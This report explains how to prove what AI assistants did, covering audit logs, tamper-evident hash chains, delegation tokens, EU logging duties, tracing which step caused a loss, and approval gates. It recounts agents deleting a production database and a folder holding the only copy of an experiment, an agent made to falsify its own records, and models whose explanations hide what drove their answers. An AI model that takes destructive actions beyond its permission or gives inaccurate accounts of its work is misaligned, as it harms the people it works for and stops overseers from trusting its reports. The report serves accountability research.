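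## What an audit trail records

Anyone who wants more than to have the error reversed usually has to prove what the assistant did. The best evidence is an audit trail, a time-ordered record of instructions, permissions, actions and approvals from which people can reconstruct events. Software writes the entries during the work, so they are better evidence than an explanation the assistant writes afterwards, such as the "confession" at PocketOS.

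*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) proposes recording eight things about every action: what the model proposed, which rules the software checked, who approved it, what ran, what changed, what information the agent had used, which version of the software was running, and who had delegated the task. It leaves out the model's written reasoning because that reasoning varies between models, can contain private information, and may be something model providers forbid customers to log.

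### A refund that went wrong

Suppose a customer orders two £60 lamps from an online shop and one arrives broken. The shop's AI assistant should refund £60 but refunds £120. A good log of the job might look like this.

| Time | Entry | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| 10:02:05 | Support clerk D. Ahmed instructs the assistant: "Refund the broken lamp on order 7714" | Who gave the instruction, and what did they ask for? |
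| 10:02:06 | Permission system allows assistant "refund-3" to issue refunds on order 7714 for Ahmed until 10:32; a manager must approve any refund above £100 | Under what permission did it act? |
| 10:02:07 | Assistant starts, with model version 5.1 and shop instructions version 12 | Which model and configuration ran? |
| 10:02:09 | Assistant reads order 7714: two lamps at £60 each, one reported broken | What had it read? |
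| 10:02:14 | Assistant calls the refund tool: order 7714, amount £120 | Which tool did it call, and with what parameters? |
| 10:03:40 | Manager L. Brandt approves; the screen read "Refund for broken lamp, order 7714" | Who approved, and what did they see? |
| 10:03:41 | Payment service replies: £120 refunded | What came back? |

Ahmed's request and the price in the order record were both correct, so the assistant introduced the error when it chose the amount. Brandt approved it, but his screen did not show the amount. If the log recorded only "approved by L. Brandt", he would look careless. A log that also included the screen's wording would suggest that the fault lies with whoever designed the screen. Recording the model version lets an expert repeat the job later, unless the developer has retired that model.

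Many logs would leave out some of this. The Internet Engineering Task Force, an internet standards body, has a working draft on identity for AI agents that lists seven fields every audit record must have. Zhao points out in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) that these include the action requested but not the details that determine its effect, such as the recipient of an email. A shop that recorded only these fields could log that its assistant had issued a refund but not the disputed amount.

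### Hash chains

Anyone who can edit a log might change it once a dispute begins. To expose such changes, each entry can store a hash, a short fingerprint that the software calculates from the entry and the previous entry's hash:

h_i = H(h_(i−1), e_i)

Here e_i is the content of entry i, and H is the function that calculates the hash. Real systems use functions such as SHA-256, for which nobody knows a practical way to find two different entries with the same hash. A simpler function, used here for illustration, multiplies the previous hash by 7, adds the refund amount, divides by 97 and keeps the remainder. The first entry uses 0 as its previous hash.

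Suppose a log contains refunds of £120, £45 and £30, and an employee changes the £120 to £60 to hide the overpayment.

| Entry | Amount | Hash stored originally | Correct hash after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | £120, changed to £60 | 23 | 60 |
| 2 | £45 | 12 | 77 |
| 3 | £30 | 17 | 84 |

If the employee changes only the amount, anyone who checks the first entry will calculate a hash of 60 but find 23 in the log. If the employee also replaces the 23 with 60, the second entry's hash should be 77, but the log has 12. To hide the change, the employee has to replace every later hash as well. The last entry is the easiest to alter because nothing follows it. When Bindschaedler and colleagues edited or deleted entries at ten positions in a log of 10,000, a simple chain exposed the change at nine of them and missed it at the final entry.

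An employee who controls the whole log can replace all three hashes with 60, 77 and 84, and the chain will be consistent again. The remedy is anchoring, which means giving a recent hash to someone outside the firm. If the shop had emailed the number 17 to its accountant that evening, the mismatch with the rewritten log, which ends in 84, would reveal the tampering. *aiAuthZ* (2026), which describes an agent permission system that keeps this kind of log, acknowledges that only an outside anchor can expose a complete rewrite.

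A firm can use a timestamping service, a public log or a blockchain as its anchor. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) notes that these require trust in different parties, and that a log the firm runs itself still requires trust in the firm, even if the software only adds entries. Bindschaedler and colleagues prefer a public blockchain for disputes between organisations because the two sides don't need to agree in advance on whom to trust. They concede that a timestamping service may be cheaper and simpler for firms that have already agreed on an auditor. The email to the accountant is enough for a £60 overpayment.

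The prototype takes about 48 millionths of a second and 512 bytes to record an event, compared with 20 millionths and 272 bytes for a plain log. It publishes one fingerprint for every 100 events, at an estimated cost per 100,000 events of $2.30 on a cheap network built on top of Ethereum, or $6,885 on Ethereum itself. If the agent produces one event per second, someone could still rewrite up to the last 100 seconds of the log unnoticed. If the firm deletes the log, the published fingerprint proves only that a log existed, not what was in it.

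### Who writes the log

A hash chain does not show that the record was true or complete when the software wrote it. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examined 16 frameworks for running AI agents. In all of them, only the software that ran the agent wrote its record.

The researchers then gave one coding agent, Aider, a hash chain and made it falsify its own records. In 14 runs it left out a reply from the model, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model never wrote. The chain passed its check all 28 times, because nobody had altered the records after Aider wrote them.

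Records can mislead even when nobody intends it. SWE-agent, a widely used coding agent, accepts one tool call at a time. When a model sent several at once, SWE-agent rejected the reply, asked for a single call and recorded neither the reply nor the rejection. With one company's model, tool calls were missing from the record for this or a similar reason in 19 of 28 runs. Overall, Dai and colleagues found 33 misleading records among the 365 they had not altered, nearly all from SWE-agent.

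Their solution is a second log that the agent's software cannot write to. It records everything that passes between that software and the model, and every program the agent starts or file it changes. Comparing the two logs exposed all 28 of Aider's falsified records. In a later test, with the rules of comparison fixed in advance, the comparison found 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered records. A dishonest firm could still rewrite both logs, but the company that provides the model may have its own copies. The researchers retrieved the provider's copies of 708 model calls, and all matched the second log exactly.

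In ordinary office work, a second record often exists. The payment service has its own record of the £120 refund, and a mail server records which emails it delivered. Events inside the firm, such as what the assistant read or what Brandt's screen displayed, are harder to confirm. If the assistant's own software is the only source for the approval, the log shows little more than that the software reported a click.

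Zhao works through an invented case of this kind. A firm states that a person approves every external email, and its policy requires a separate permission server to record each approval for emails with attachments. For one email with an attachment, the agent's log contains a confirmation from its own chat window, but the permission server has no matching approval. If the server's log is complete, this email disproves the firm's statement, read as a claim about its policy. To prove the statement, the firm would have to show that every such email had an approval and that no emails were missing from the record. For another email, the server's log for the relevant hour has been lost, and Zhao concludes that nobody can say whether the approval existed. This seems logically right, but a court still has to decide the case and may count the missing log against the firm.

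### Recording who delegated to whom

A log is much less useful if it cannot distinguish the assistant from the person it works for. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) warns that agents often impersonate their users, so the outside service cannot tell which of them acted. A log that identified people only by their access tokens would attribute the PocketOS deletion to Crane, because he created the token that the agent found. The alternative is a token that names both the user who delegated the task and the agent carrying it out.

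*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) proposes three linked tokens. The first identifies the user, the second identifies the agent, and the third grants the agent authority. The user digitally signs the third token, which refers to the other two, sets out what the agent may do and when the permission expires, and can include a way to cancel it. A service can check all this before acting on the agent's request. The grant resembles the signed mandates used for payments, but it can cover any kind of task.

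A grant of permission needs exact limits, but people usually give instructions in ordinary language. South and colleagues suggest that a model should translate the user's words into precise rules, which the user then checks. A user might write that the agent can edit the folders for one project but not the financial ones, and the model would list the folders by name. Ordinary access controls would then enforce the list even if the agent misunderstood its task.

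Chains of assistants are harder to record. OAuth, the standard that lets people give one app access to their account with another, assumes a single step from the user to the app. *AI Identity* (2026) reported in April that no widely used token could carry a verifiable chain of several steps. *OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* (2025), a proposed extension to a common login standard, would require the receiving system to check every step and would prevent assistants from passing on more permission than they had. For example, a freight company's assistant that wasn't allowed to redirect goods could let a customs broker's assistant fill in the forms for one shipment, but couldn't let it redirect the goods.

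*An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026) gives the example of a traveller who asks their agent for a cheap flight. The agent contacts a booking agency's agent, which contacts an airline's agent, and the traveller ends up with a business-class ticket that they cannot cancel. Under the proposed design, each participant would keep its own records of conversations, actions, delegations and changes in permission. Every record would carry the same reference number, so that an auditor could put them together and find out which agent went wrong. The document is an individual proposal that the IETF has not adopted. Kühlewind and Birkholz accept that the design would not help if a service refused to keep records or if all the operators colluded.

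Even a complete record of permissions might not explain the expensive ticket, because each agent could have had permission to book it. Tomašev and colleagues warn that small misunderstandings spread quickly down a long chain of agents if each one carries out its instructions without questioning them. The records therefore need to include the wording of each instruction as well as the permission that came with it. If the traveller wrote "cheap" and the airline's agent received only a date and a destination, the error occurred somewhere between them.

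Some systems identify only the responsible person. *Pegasus AI Studio* (Thareja, Rynge and colleagues, 2026) describes a working service through which scientists use AI agents on shared computers. Every job carries the scientist's identity, even when the agent submits it, so the computing centre knows who has to answer for the job. The identity alone does not show whether the scientist or the agent submitted it.

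### Which workflow records name a person

Software teams keep unusually detailed records of their work, so their tools are a good place to look for a responsible human. In *Where Accountability Lives*, Farrag and Saber (2026) collected 121 items, mostly product documentation for four coding agents (GitHub Copilot, Devin, Cursor and Claude Code) along with 18 policy documents from seven companies. They divided the work into nine events, from assigning a task to deploying the finished code. For each event, they asked who may act, who is named in the record, who must check, who bears the consequences and what record remains.

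The four products attribute an agent's work differently. When Copilot saves a change, the record lists the agent as author and the person who assigned the task as co-author, and links to the session log. Devin's changes appear under the name of a bot. Claude Code can reply to reviewers from the user's own account, with only a label in the text to show that an agent wrote the reply. Cursor's changes carry a badge identifying Cursor as the source, but its documentation does not specify whether the agent or the user counts as the author.

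Most of the companies' terms make users responsible for checking what the agent produces, but Farrag and Saber's main finding is that no record at any of the nine events would show that somebody had done so. A developer can read a change carefully and accept it without leaving any sign of having read it, unless the team requires a formal review. Cursor also sells a feature that approves changes it rates as low-risk. The feature can run under the account of whoever set it up, so the approval record might name a person who never saw the change.

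GitHub's audit log records that somebody submitted a review, but not whether they approved the change or only commented on it, and it keeps these entries for 180 days. Farrag and Saber conclude that seven months later nobody can find out from the published record who endorsed a change. Their conclusion seems too strong, because GitHub also displays approvals on the page for each proposed change, where they normally stay visible. But the owner can remove that page by deleting the project, so it is weak evidence against the owner.

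The study covers what companies had published by mid-August 2026 and does not show what teams do. An independent coder agreed with 23 of the 25 classifications tested, but later readers refuted five of eight claims that something was missing from the documentation. The main finding is also a claim of this kind, but the second author reread the product documentation and did not refute it. The policy documents never mention the nine events in the sense that developers use. A firm therefore has to decide which record would count as proof that work was checked.

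### Logging duties in the EU

The EU's AI Act requires logs only for high-risk systems, such as recruitment software. The shop's refund assistant would not normally count as high-risk, and neither would most coding agents.

| Article | Who it binds | Duty |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Developers of high-risk systems | Build the system so that it can record events automatically throughout its lifetime |
| 19 | Providers (companies that put the system on the market) | Keep the logs under their control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months |
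| 26(6) | Deployers | Keep the logs under their control for the same minimum period |

Other laws, particularly data protection law, can change the six-month minimum. Like the right to an explanation under Article 86, these duties will now start on 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment. For AI in products already subject to EU safety rules, they will start on 2 August 2028.

Article 12 of the EU AI Act describes what the logs are for, such as identifying risks and monitoring the system in use, but it specifies their contents only for systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces. Those logs must include the time of each use, the database searched, the data that produced a match and the people who verified the result. A similar list for recruitment systems would have been more useful to rejected applicants than a general duty to record events.

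Six months is also short compared with the time people have to sue. German law generally allows three years from the end of the year in which the claimant learned of the claim, so a firm could lawfully delete its logs long before a lawsuit begins. The duty to keep logs also covers only those under a firm's control, so a deployer that uses a vendor's hosted assistant may have only part of the record. The person affected should write to both companies quickly and ask them to keep everything. In the US, a company that reasonably expects a lawsuit has to preserve relevant evidence.

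None of the three articles gives the affected person a right to see the logs. That person may get some information through the GDPR, which entitles people to access data about themselves. In a 2023 case about the Finnish bank Pankki S, the EU's Court of Justice held that a customer could find out when and why the bank had looked at his data, but usually not which employees had. A customer who wants to know who approved a decision may therefore need a court order.

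### Privacy, cost and the log-keeper's interest

An assistant's log can contain customers' messages, medical details and a minute-by-minute account of an employee's day. Keeping the log longer makes the firm more likely to be able to answer a claim, but it also makes a thief or a curious manager more likely to read it. Linking records across companies adds another risk because, as Kühlewind and Birkholz point out, a reference number that follows a task from one service to the next also lets those services track the user.

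Firms can reduce this conflict by storing sensitive content separately from the hashes. *aiAuthZ* encrypts the content and erases it after a set period, but keeps the hashes and the record of each decision, so the chain still passes its check. Bindschaedler and colleagues encrypt each event with its own key, which lets a firm show an auditor three disputed events out of a thousand without revealing the rest. Thareja and colleagues record each scientist's usage but save their conversations only with consent. These methods don't help if the firm erases the text of an instruction before anyone complains, because the text can't be recovered from its hash.

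Computing costs are a weak reason for keeping poor logs. The second log in Dai and colleagues' experiments took up 2.78 times as much space as the records it checked, mainly because some agents rewrote their whole file at every step and the researchers kept every version. Storing that much text is cheap, and it costs more to decide what to record, connect systems that different companies built, and answer requests for the data.

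The log-keeper's self-interest is probably a bigger obstacle. The shop's log records that its approval screen left out the amount, and a claimant would need that evidence to prove carelessness. A firm that expects to be the defendant may prefer a log that contains only Brandt's name. Regulators and courts encourage firms to keep fuller records. Ferguson of the FTC has praised audit trails, and missing or withheld records can count against a firm in court. But these pressures work only if somebody brings a case, and few people do over £60.

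Fuller logs can also protect the firm and its staff. Brandt has good reason to want the wording of his screen on record, and the shop can use the assistant's exact request to show its vendor what went wrong. Buyers can secure such records most easily before signing the contract, and Zhao advises them to ask vendors who writes each record and whether the buyer can obtain it.

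## Finding the step that caused the loss

A complete log records what happened and in what order, but not which event caused the loss. To find the cause, an investigator builds a timeline, marks where the work went wrong, and checks for each step whether the loss would still have happened if that step had gone differently.

The timeline should include what changed as well as what the assistant reported. *Beyond the All-in-One Agent* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests teams of office agents by comparing the company's databases before and after each job, and an investigator with a backup can do the same. The investigator should also check the clocks, because if the bank's clock runs two minutes behind the firm's, a payment can appear to have left before the assistant released it.

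### A misread invoice

Suppose a supplier sends a firm a scanned invoice for £1,400. The firm's AI assistant processes it in five steps and pays £7,400. The supplier then goes bankrupt, so the firm cannot get the extra £6,000 back.

| Step | What happened | If only this step had gone differently |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Read the invoice | The assistant mistakes the 1 for a 7 and records £7,400 | The firm pays £1,400 |
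| 2. Match it to an order | The supplier and order number match, so the invoice passes; the check ignores the amount | A check of the amount stops the payment |
| 3. Check the budget | The department has £20,000 left, so the invoice passes | No change, because a perfect budget check would also pass it |
| 4. Schedule the payment | The bank's software warns that the sum is unusually large for this supplier; the assistant confirms it | The assistant stops and the firm loses nothing |
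| 5. Pay | The bank sends £7,400 | The bank would have to refuse an order its customer had confirmed |

The first error was the misreading at step 1, but it caused no loss until the payment went out at step 5. The last good chance to stop the payment was at step 4.

The party at fault may have made its mistake before the day of the invoice. Suppose the vendor had warned customers that the assistant misreads about one figure in 500, and had built a comparison of amounts into step 2 for that reason. In March, the firm's finance manager switched the comparison off because delivery charges kept triggering it. A court could well find that the firm was the careless party, but the investigator would find the manager's decision only in the history of the firm's settings, not in the log of this invoice.

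Correcting any one of steps 1, 2 and 4 would have prevented the loss, so asking what would have happened otherwise does not identify a single cause. The firm will blame the misreading, and the vendor will blame the missing comparison. Burgess (2026), in *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence*, would side with the vendor. Under his "Downstream Principle", whoever receives an output is responsible for using it because they are free to refuse it. This is reasonable for a firm that had the right amount in its own purchase order, but harsh on a patient who follows an assistant's wrong advice on a dose and has nothing to compare it with. Burgess expects that investigators will usually have to divide responsibility rather than find a single culprit.

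### Running the job again

Rerunning a job with one step changed may not show whether that step caused the loss, because even an unchanged job can come out differently. Language models usually generate text partly at random. The developer may have updated or retired the model since the first run. The data may also have changed, for instance because the firm's system now marks the purchase order as paid.

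Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) found in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* that copying the whole system does not fully solve this. They saved a test environment at 24 points partway through tasks and continued from exact copies. For simplicity, they used a fixed procedure instead of a language model, but the environment's tools failed at random. When tools failed 5% of the time, copies from 9 of the 24 points departed from the original run. When tools failed 20% of the time, copies from 20 of the points did.

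The copies always agreed with one another, so an investigator who compared them only with each other would have trusted them. The snapshots had left out the computer's place in its sequence of random numbers. Once the researchers saved that too, every copy matched the original. Outsiders may be unable to save it when a model runs on a provider's servers. The differences never changed the final result in this experiment, so counting them may overstate how much they matter in practice.

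Pakhomov and Nijkamp want anyone who blames a failure on an earlier event to restore the system to that moment, change only that event, and let the agent continue. They also want that person to report how closely a rerun without the change follows the original. This standard is demanding for a dispute over £6,000 but sensible for an expert witness in a large case.

An investigator who can't reproduce a run exactly can still repeat it many times to estimate how often each error happens. If the assistant reads the same scan 200 times and gets £7,400 in six of them, it has roughly a 3% chance of misreading that scan the same way again. If it also dismisses the bank's warning in 70 of 100 runs, the vendor has a design problem, whereas one dismissal in 100 would mean the firm was unlucky.

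Failing to reproduce the error proves much less than reproducing it. If an error has a 1% chance of occurring in each run, the chance of not seeing it in 100 runs is 0.99^100, or about 37%. The investigator would need about 300 runs to bring that below 5%.

### Software that looks for the faulty step

Five steps are easy to read, but agents now take hundreds, and the obvious places to look for the error are often wrong. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) covers 2,518 agent runs in programming, computer use and science. In 84.1% of the failed programming and computer-use runs, the last step looked correct. Some runs that passed their tests had done serious damage along the way. One agent ran out of disk space, deleted the largest folder it could find and finished its task, but the folder held the only copy of an experiment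 that had been running for weeks. A keyword search missed 77% of the 65 unsafe actions the researchers found.

Researchers have therefore tried giving the log to a language model and asking it to name the cause. Shaokun Zhang and colleagues began this line of work in 2025 with Who&When, a dataset of failed runs from 127 systems of cooperating agents. People read each run and labelled the agent responsible and the decisive step, meaning the earliest step whose correction would have made the run succeed. In the invoice example, that would be step 1. The researchers had models read the whole log at once, go through it step by step, or repeatedly halve it to find the error. The best method for naming the agent was right 53.5% of the time, and the best for naming the step was right 14.2% of the time.

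Models have since improved a lot at identifying the step that caused the loss. *CatchBench* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven models on 126 of the Who&When runs. GPT-5.5 did best, with 45.2%, compared with 11.9% for random guessing. In repeated tests outside the main comparison, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 scored between 45.2% and 50.0%. The comparison with 2025 probably overstates the improvement, because *CatchBench* left out 58 runs from hand-built systems, which differ in length and format.

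Long runs remain harder. Rahman and colleagues had people mark the first mistake in each run, then asked six leading models to find it. The best model found it in 26.8% of failed programming runs and 32.3% of failed computer-use runs. Counting answers within three steps of the mistake as correct raised the best scores to 48.7% and 54.2%. The researchers also trained a much smaller model, Scout, to find first mistakes, and it did so more accurately than the large general models.

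When models pick the wrong step, they often pick a later one in the same chain of events. *Diagnosing with Insights* (2026) reports that GPT-5.1 frequently named a later check, or the step where the agent submitted its answer. With the invoice, this would mean picking step 4 when the misreading happened at step 1. That answer is wrong in the benchmark, but it would help someone looking for the last chance to stop the payment.

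*Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) argues that low scores mostly reflect tests that accept only one cause when several are plausible. Rahman and colleagues' results partly support this, since they found no single turning point in about 43% of failed runs. But ambiguity cannot explain all the low scores. Their two human readers scored 0.73 for agreement on which step came first, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, so people can often agree on an answer that the models miss.

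*Who&When Pro* (2026) reduces the ambiguity by creating failures with a known cause. It replayed successful runs up to a chosen point and inserted one error. According to *ReCast* (2026), *Who&When Pro* kept only the cases in which that error made the run fail. This produced 12,326 labelled failures, though an inserted error may be easier or harder to spot than one an agent makes by itself.

If a tool identifies the right step half the time, its output alone cannot prove causation in a court that requires a cause to be more likely than not. A human expert can still use it to decide which part of a 200-step log to read first.

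### What an assistant's own explanation is worth

It is quicker to ask the assistant what went wrong, as Crane did after the PocketOS deletion. According to the AI Incident Database's *AI Coding Agent Powered by Claude Opus 4.6 Deletes Production Database* (2026), the agent wrote that it had broken its safety rules and had guessed, without checking or reading Railway's documentation, that the deletion would affect only the staging environment.

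When a model is asked why it deleted data, it writes a new explanation based on the conversation so far. It can reread its earlier commands, but it has no record of the calculations that produced them. A different model given the same conversation would probably write much the same confession, even though it had deleted nothing. The way the question is asked also affects the answer. If an angry customer asks an assistant why it broke the rules, the assistant is likely to accept the accusation.

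An investigator should therefore check each claim in the confession separately. A good log would show whether the agent had opened Railway's documentation and which rules it had received, so the confession adds nothing on these points. No log entry could confirm the agent's claim that it guessed, but the investigator could test it by recreating the situation many times, telling the agent in half of the runs that the volume also holds production data, and seeing whether it deletes the volume less often in those runs.

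Experiments give good reason to be cautious about a model's explanation of its own answer. In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues gave models multiple-choice examples in which the correct answer was always A. The models then often chose A wrongly on new questions, and their explanations almost never mentioned the pattern. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic added hints about the answer to questions for models that write out their reasoning before answering. When a hint had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time on average and DeepSeek R1 39%.

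Models seem to have some access to their own workings. In another Anthropic study from 2025, researchers planted a concept in Claude Opus 4.1's internal activity, and the model detected and named it about 20% of the time. These models are old by now, and newer ones may describe themselves more accurately. But a court would still need outside evidence to tell an accurate explanation from an invented one.

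Reasoning that a model wrote before it acted is better evidence than its answer to a later question, because no one had yet blamed the model for an error. Outsiders seldom see this reasoning in full. *GameXpert-Bench* (2026), a test of coding agents, had to rely on summaries because the providers of leading models generally do not release the raw reasoning.

An assistant is also a poor reviewer of its own work. Rahman and colleagues found that when nothing was visibly broken, agents noticed their first mistake in about one run in seven. Pakhomov and Nijkamp describe an experiment in which researchers showed models the same false statement either as the model's own earlier thought or as text from a user or a tool. Models corrected the statement 23 to 93 percentage points more often when it appeared to come from a user or a tool. An investigator who wants a model's opinion should probably start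 a fresh conversation and present the log as somebody else's work.

### When every assistant did its own job

When several assistants share a task, the log may contain no obviously faulty step. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews et al., 2026) compared single agents with teams running on the same model. In one task, the agents had to build software that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The instructions were to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost per patient below $1,000, but it was impossible to do both. The single agent did the whole job, while in the team a manager agent divided it among eight coding agents.

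With Claude Mythos Preview, the team's software caught 59 percentage points fewer of the sepsis cases than the single agent's software did. The gap was 36 points with Claude Opus 4.7 and about one point with Claude Sonnet 4.6. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models. A firm therefore cannot predict how a team will behave by testing the model alone.

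The researchers attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility, the psychological term for people's tendency to do less about a problem when others could also deal with it. The team's agents kept to their own parts and were less likely to test the finished software on real data, so they saw fewer of its failures. When they did see one, they more often ignored it, explained it away or left it to another agent.

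Srinivasan and colleagues recorded whether any agent in a run had tested the whole system, noticed harm and tried to fix it. Across all the models, single agents scored 24.1 points higher than teams. Among runs that were alike in those three behaviours, the difference shrank to 3.9 points, so the behaviours account for 84% of it.

That figure calls for some caution. The researchers used another model to label the behaviours and told it beforehand how each run had turned out, which could have biased the labels, although it had to support each one with a quotation. In the news task, the same behaviours consistently explained part of the gap for only one of the five models. All the models were Anthropic's. The sepsis goals also conflicted, so a team that missed more patients saved more money.

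The most reliable remedy was to make one agent responsible for the safety of the whole system, with power to change the others' work, and to have the manager write down the safety requirements at the start. Group chats and mutual review did not reliably help.

Each coding agent may have done exactly what the manager agent asked, so an investigator looking for the agent that made the mistake may not find one. The mistake was dividing the work without assigning anyone to check the result, which the people who set up the team could have avoided. The firm with the misread invoice made a similar mistake when it switched off the only check that compared the amount with the purchase order.

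### Who has to prove what

Whoever claims compensation normally has to prove what caused the loss, and the defendant has to prove its defences. If the firm sued the vendor over the invoice, it would need to show that the assistant misread the figure, which is easy with the scan. The vendor would need to show that the firm had switched off the comparison. Proof is harder when the other side holds the records, so EU product liability law lets courts presume a defect if the defendant withholds evidence.

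English courts presume that a computer was working properly unless there is evidence to the contrary. Until 2000, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 allowed criminal courts to admit a document produced by a computer only if there was proof that the computer had been operating properly. According to the Law Gazette, the Law Commission thought the section served "no useful purpose", and Parliament repealed it. The EWI's *Call for evidence Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* explains that if one party now shows that the software may have been faulty, whoever relies on it must prove that it was working properly.

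The Post Office cases show how hard it can be to find the step that caused a loss. From 1999, the Post Office used an accounting system called Horizon, which reported shortfalls at branches where no money was missing. The Post Office prosecuted the sub-postmasters who ran those branches, and courts wrongly convicted hundreds of them. Seema Misra, accused of taking about £74,000, went to prison in 2010. Her defence had asked for more information about faults in Horizon but did not get all of it.

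The sub-postmasters could rebut the presumption only with evidence about the software, and the Post Office and its supplier, Fujitsu, held most of it. In 2019, in a case brought by 555 people, a High Court judge found that bugs in Horizon could cause false shortfalls. The Court of Appeal quashed Misra's conviction in 2021, and Parliament overturned most of the remaining convictions by statute in 2024. People convicted on evidence from an earlier Post Office program are still fighting their cases, according to Computer Weekly's *Post Office Capture appeal objections not 'right, just or fair'* (2026).

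The UK government's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) asked for views on changing the presumption. When announcing it, the government acknowledged that a change could help defendants question computer evidence and would require more of the party that supplies it. The Ministry of Justice also worried that making prosecutors prove every device reliable would slow cases down. The call for evidence has closed, but it did not change the law. It also covered only criminal cases, whereas most disputes over delegated work are civil.

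The presumption suits AI assistants badly. Probable Futures, a research project that responded to the government, considers both section 69 and the rule that replaced it outdated for probabilistic systems. An assistant that normally misreads one figure in 500 is still "working properly" when it misreads one, so proof that it was working properly does little to establish whether a particular figure is right. It would make more sense to presume only that the logging software stored what the assistant produced, without presuming that the output was correct.

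The court's presumption matters most when the original recording is gone. Suppose a customer orders ten boxes by phone, the shop's AI assistant records 100, and the shop deletes the recording. If the court presumes that the assistant heard correctly, the customer has to find some evidence that it may have misheard, such as the vendor's published error rate or complaints from other customers. If the court presumes only that the system stored the number accurately, the shop still has to prove that the customer said 100.

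## Why a person is asked to authorise an action

The dispute over the ten boxes probably would not have started if the shop's assistant had read the order back and waited for the customer to confirm it. That pause is an authorisation gate, a point where an assistant must wait until a person or another check allows the action.

People mean different things when they ask for a "human in the loop". Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, trace the idea to aviation, where the human prevents accidents, to autonomous weapons, where the human authorises serious actions, and to machine learning, where the human supplies feedback for training. An office worker who clicks "approve" may be doing all three at once.

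### Reasons that survive a better assistant

The usual reason to require a person's approval is to catch errors. Suppose an assistant attempts 10,000 actions and gets 200 wrong. A reviewer catches 120 of the errors but also stops 3% of the correct actions, which is 294. Leaving aside the reviewer's wages, the review is worthwhile if a wrong action does more than about two and a half times as much harm as a needless refusal (294 ÷ 120). Now suppose a better assistant gets only 10 wrong. The same reviewer catches 6 and stops about 300 correct actions, so a wrong action has to do more than about 50 times as much harm as a needless refusal. Deleting a database by mistake might do that much harm, but a mistaken refund almost certainly does not.

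A reviewer can catch an assistant's errors without being more accurate than the assistant, as long as the two make different mistakes. A proofreader, for example, can find mistakes in the work of a better writer. This reason for requiring authorisation weakens as assistants improve, so a firm that relies on it should expect to remove approval steps over time.

Even an assistant that never made mistakes would need a person's consent to sell their house or send their medical records to an insurer. Similarly, a surgeon usually knows better than the patient whether an operation is wise, but still needs the patient's agreement. People can often give an assistant permission in advance, so the need for consent does not justify an approval request at every step. Consent must also come from the right person. When Andrew Bird's agent removed a stranger from a gym's waiting list, a confirmation prompt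 would have gone to Bird, who could not consent on the stranger's behalf.

A person may also know something the assistant does not. For example, a manager might have heard that a supplier is about to go bankrupt, which nobody has written down. Without that information, even an assistant that is right more often than the manager will make the wrong decision. Asking a person therefore remains useful as assistants improve, though less so as firms connect them to more of their records. The assistant is more likely to learn what the manager knows if it asks "Is there any reason not to pay this supplier today?" rather than "Approve payment?"

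Some firms ask a person to authorise an action so that someone identifiable will answer for the result, since nobody can sack or sue software. This is a poor reason to require approval, because the firm usually answers for its assistant whether or not an employee approved the action. Naming the employee is useful only if that employee could have changed the result. A firm can instead name whoever set the assistant's limits, who probably had more influence over the error and more time to think.

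### How a gate works

An approval rule must specify when the assistant has to stop. Singapore's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, published in January 2026, asks organisations to define the points that need human approval. In a report on managing the risks of agents, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) list the framework's four triggers: high-stakes decisions, irreversible actions, unusual behaviour, and limits set by the user. The misread invoice would have met at least one of these triggers, but the bank's warning about the unusual sum went to the assistant instead of a person.

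Software outside the assistant should enforce the rule requiring authorisation. In one mode of Claude Code, a second model blocks certain risky actions until a person retries them. But Farrag and Saber note that limits a user has only stated in conversation can disappear when the tool shortens the conversation to save space.

The reviewer has to see what will happen. L. Brandt, the manager in the lamp example, approved a £120 refund on a screen that left out the amount. A useful screen shows the exact action, whether anyone can undo it, and evidence from a source other than the assistant, such as the original order. Some products let the reviewer do more than accept or refuse. Bengio and colleagues describe how LangChain's software lets people edit a proposed action, and how Amazon's can return control to a person, who can then change details or add context. These options are useful when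 the reviewer has information the assistant lacks.

The firm must also decide who may approve an action. GitHub does not let a developer who asked its agent for a change approve that change, so where a project requires approvals, a second person must review it. Many such checks are optional. Farrag and Saber examined 15 mechanisms that pause a coding agent's work until someone or something checks it. According to the vendors, users can switch off, decline to switch on, or sometimes bypass 13 of them.

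If nobody answers a request for approval, the assistant should not take an irreversible action. GitHub, for instance, deletes an automated job that has waited 30 days for approval. But delay can do harm, as when a patient's repeat prescription waits all weekend for a doctor, so an approval step may need a deputy for when the usual approver is away. Where delay would do more harm than a mistake, as with freezing a card that a thief seems to be using, the assistant should act first and let a person reverse the action later.

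An approval must also apply to one exact action. Suppose Brandt approves a £60 refund and the assistant then submits £120. The gate can store a hash of the order number, amount and account that Brandt saw, and stop the payment if the hash of what the assistant submits is different. The approval should expire, and it should work only once so that the assistant can't send the £60 twice.

Software teams often accept a looser form of authorisation. On GitHub, a change that is set to merge automatically may merge when the approver is no longer checking it. It can then include edits that someone with write access made after the approval, unless the project has turned on optional protections against this.

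### Plans, steps, reviews and samples

If an assistant has to move 400 client files to a new system, for example, a person can approve the plan, approve each step, review the work afterwards or check a sample.

| Form of oversight | What the person does | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Approving the plan | Reads one page before any file moves | The assistant may depart from the plan or meet something it did not cover |
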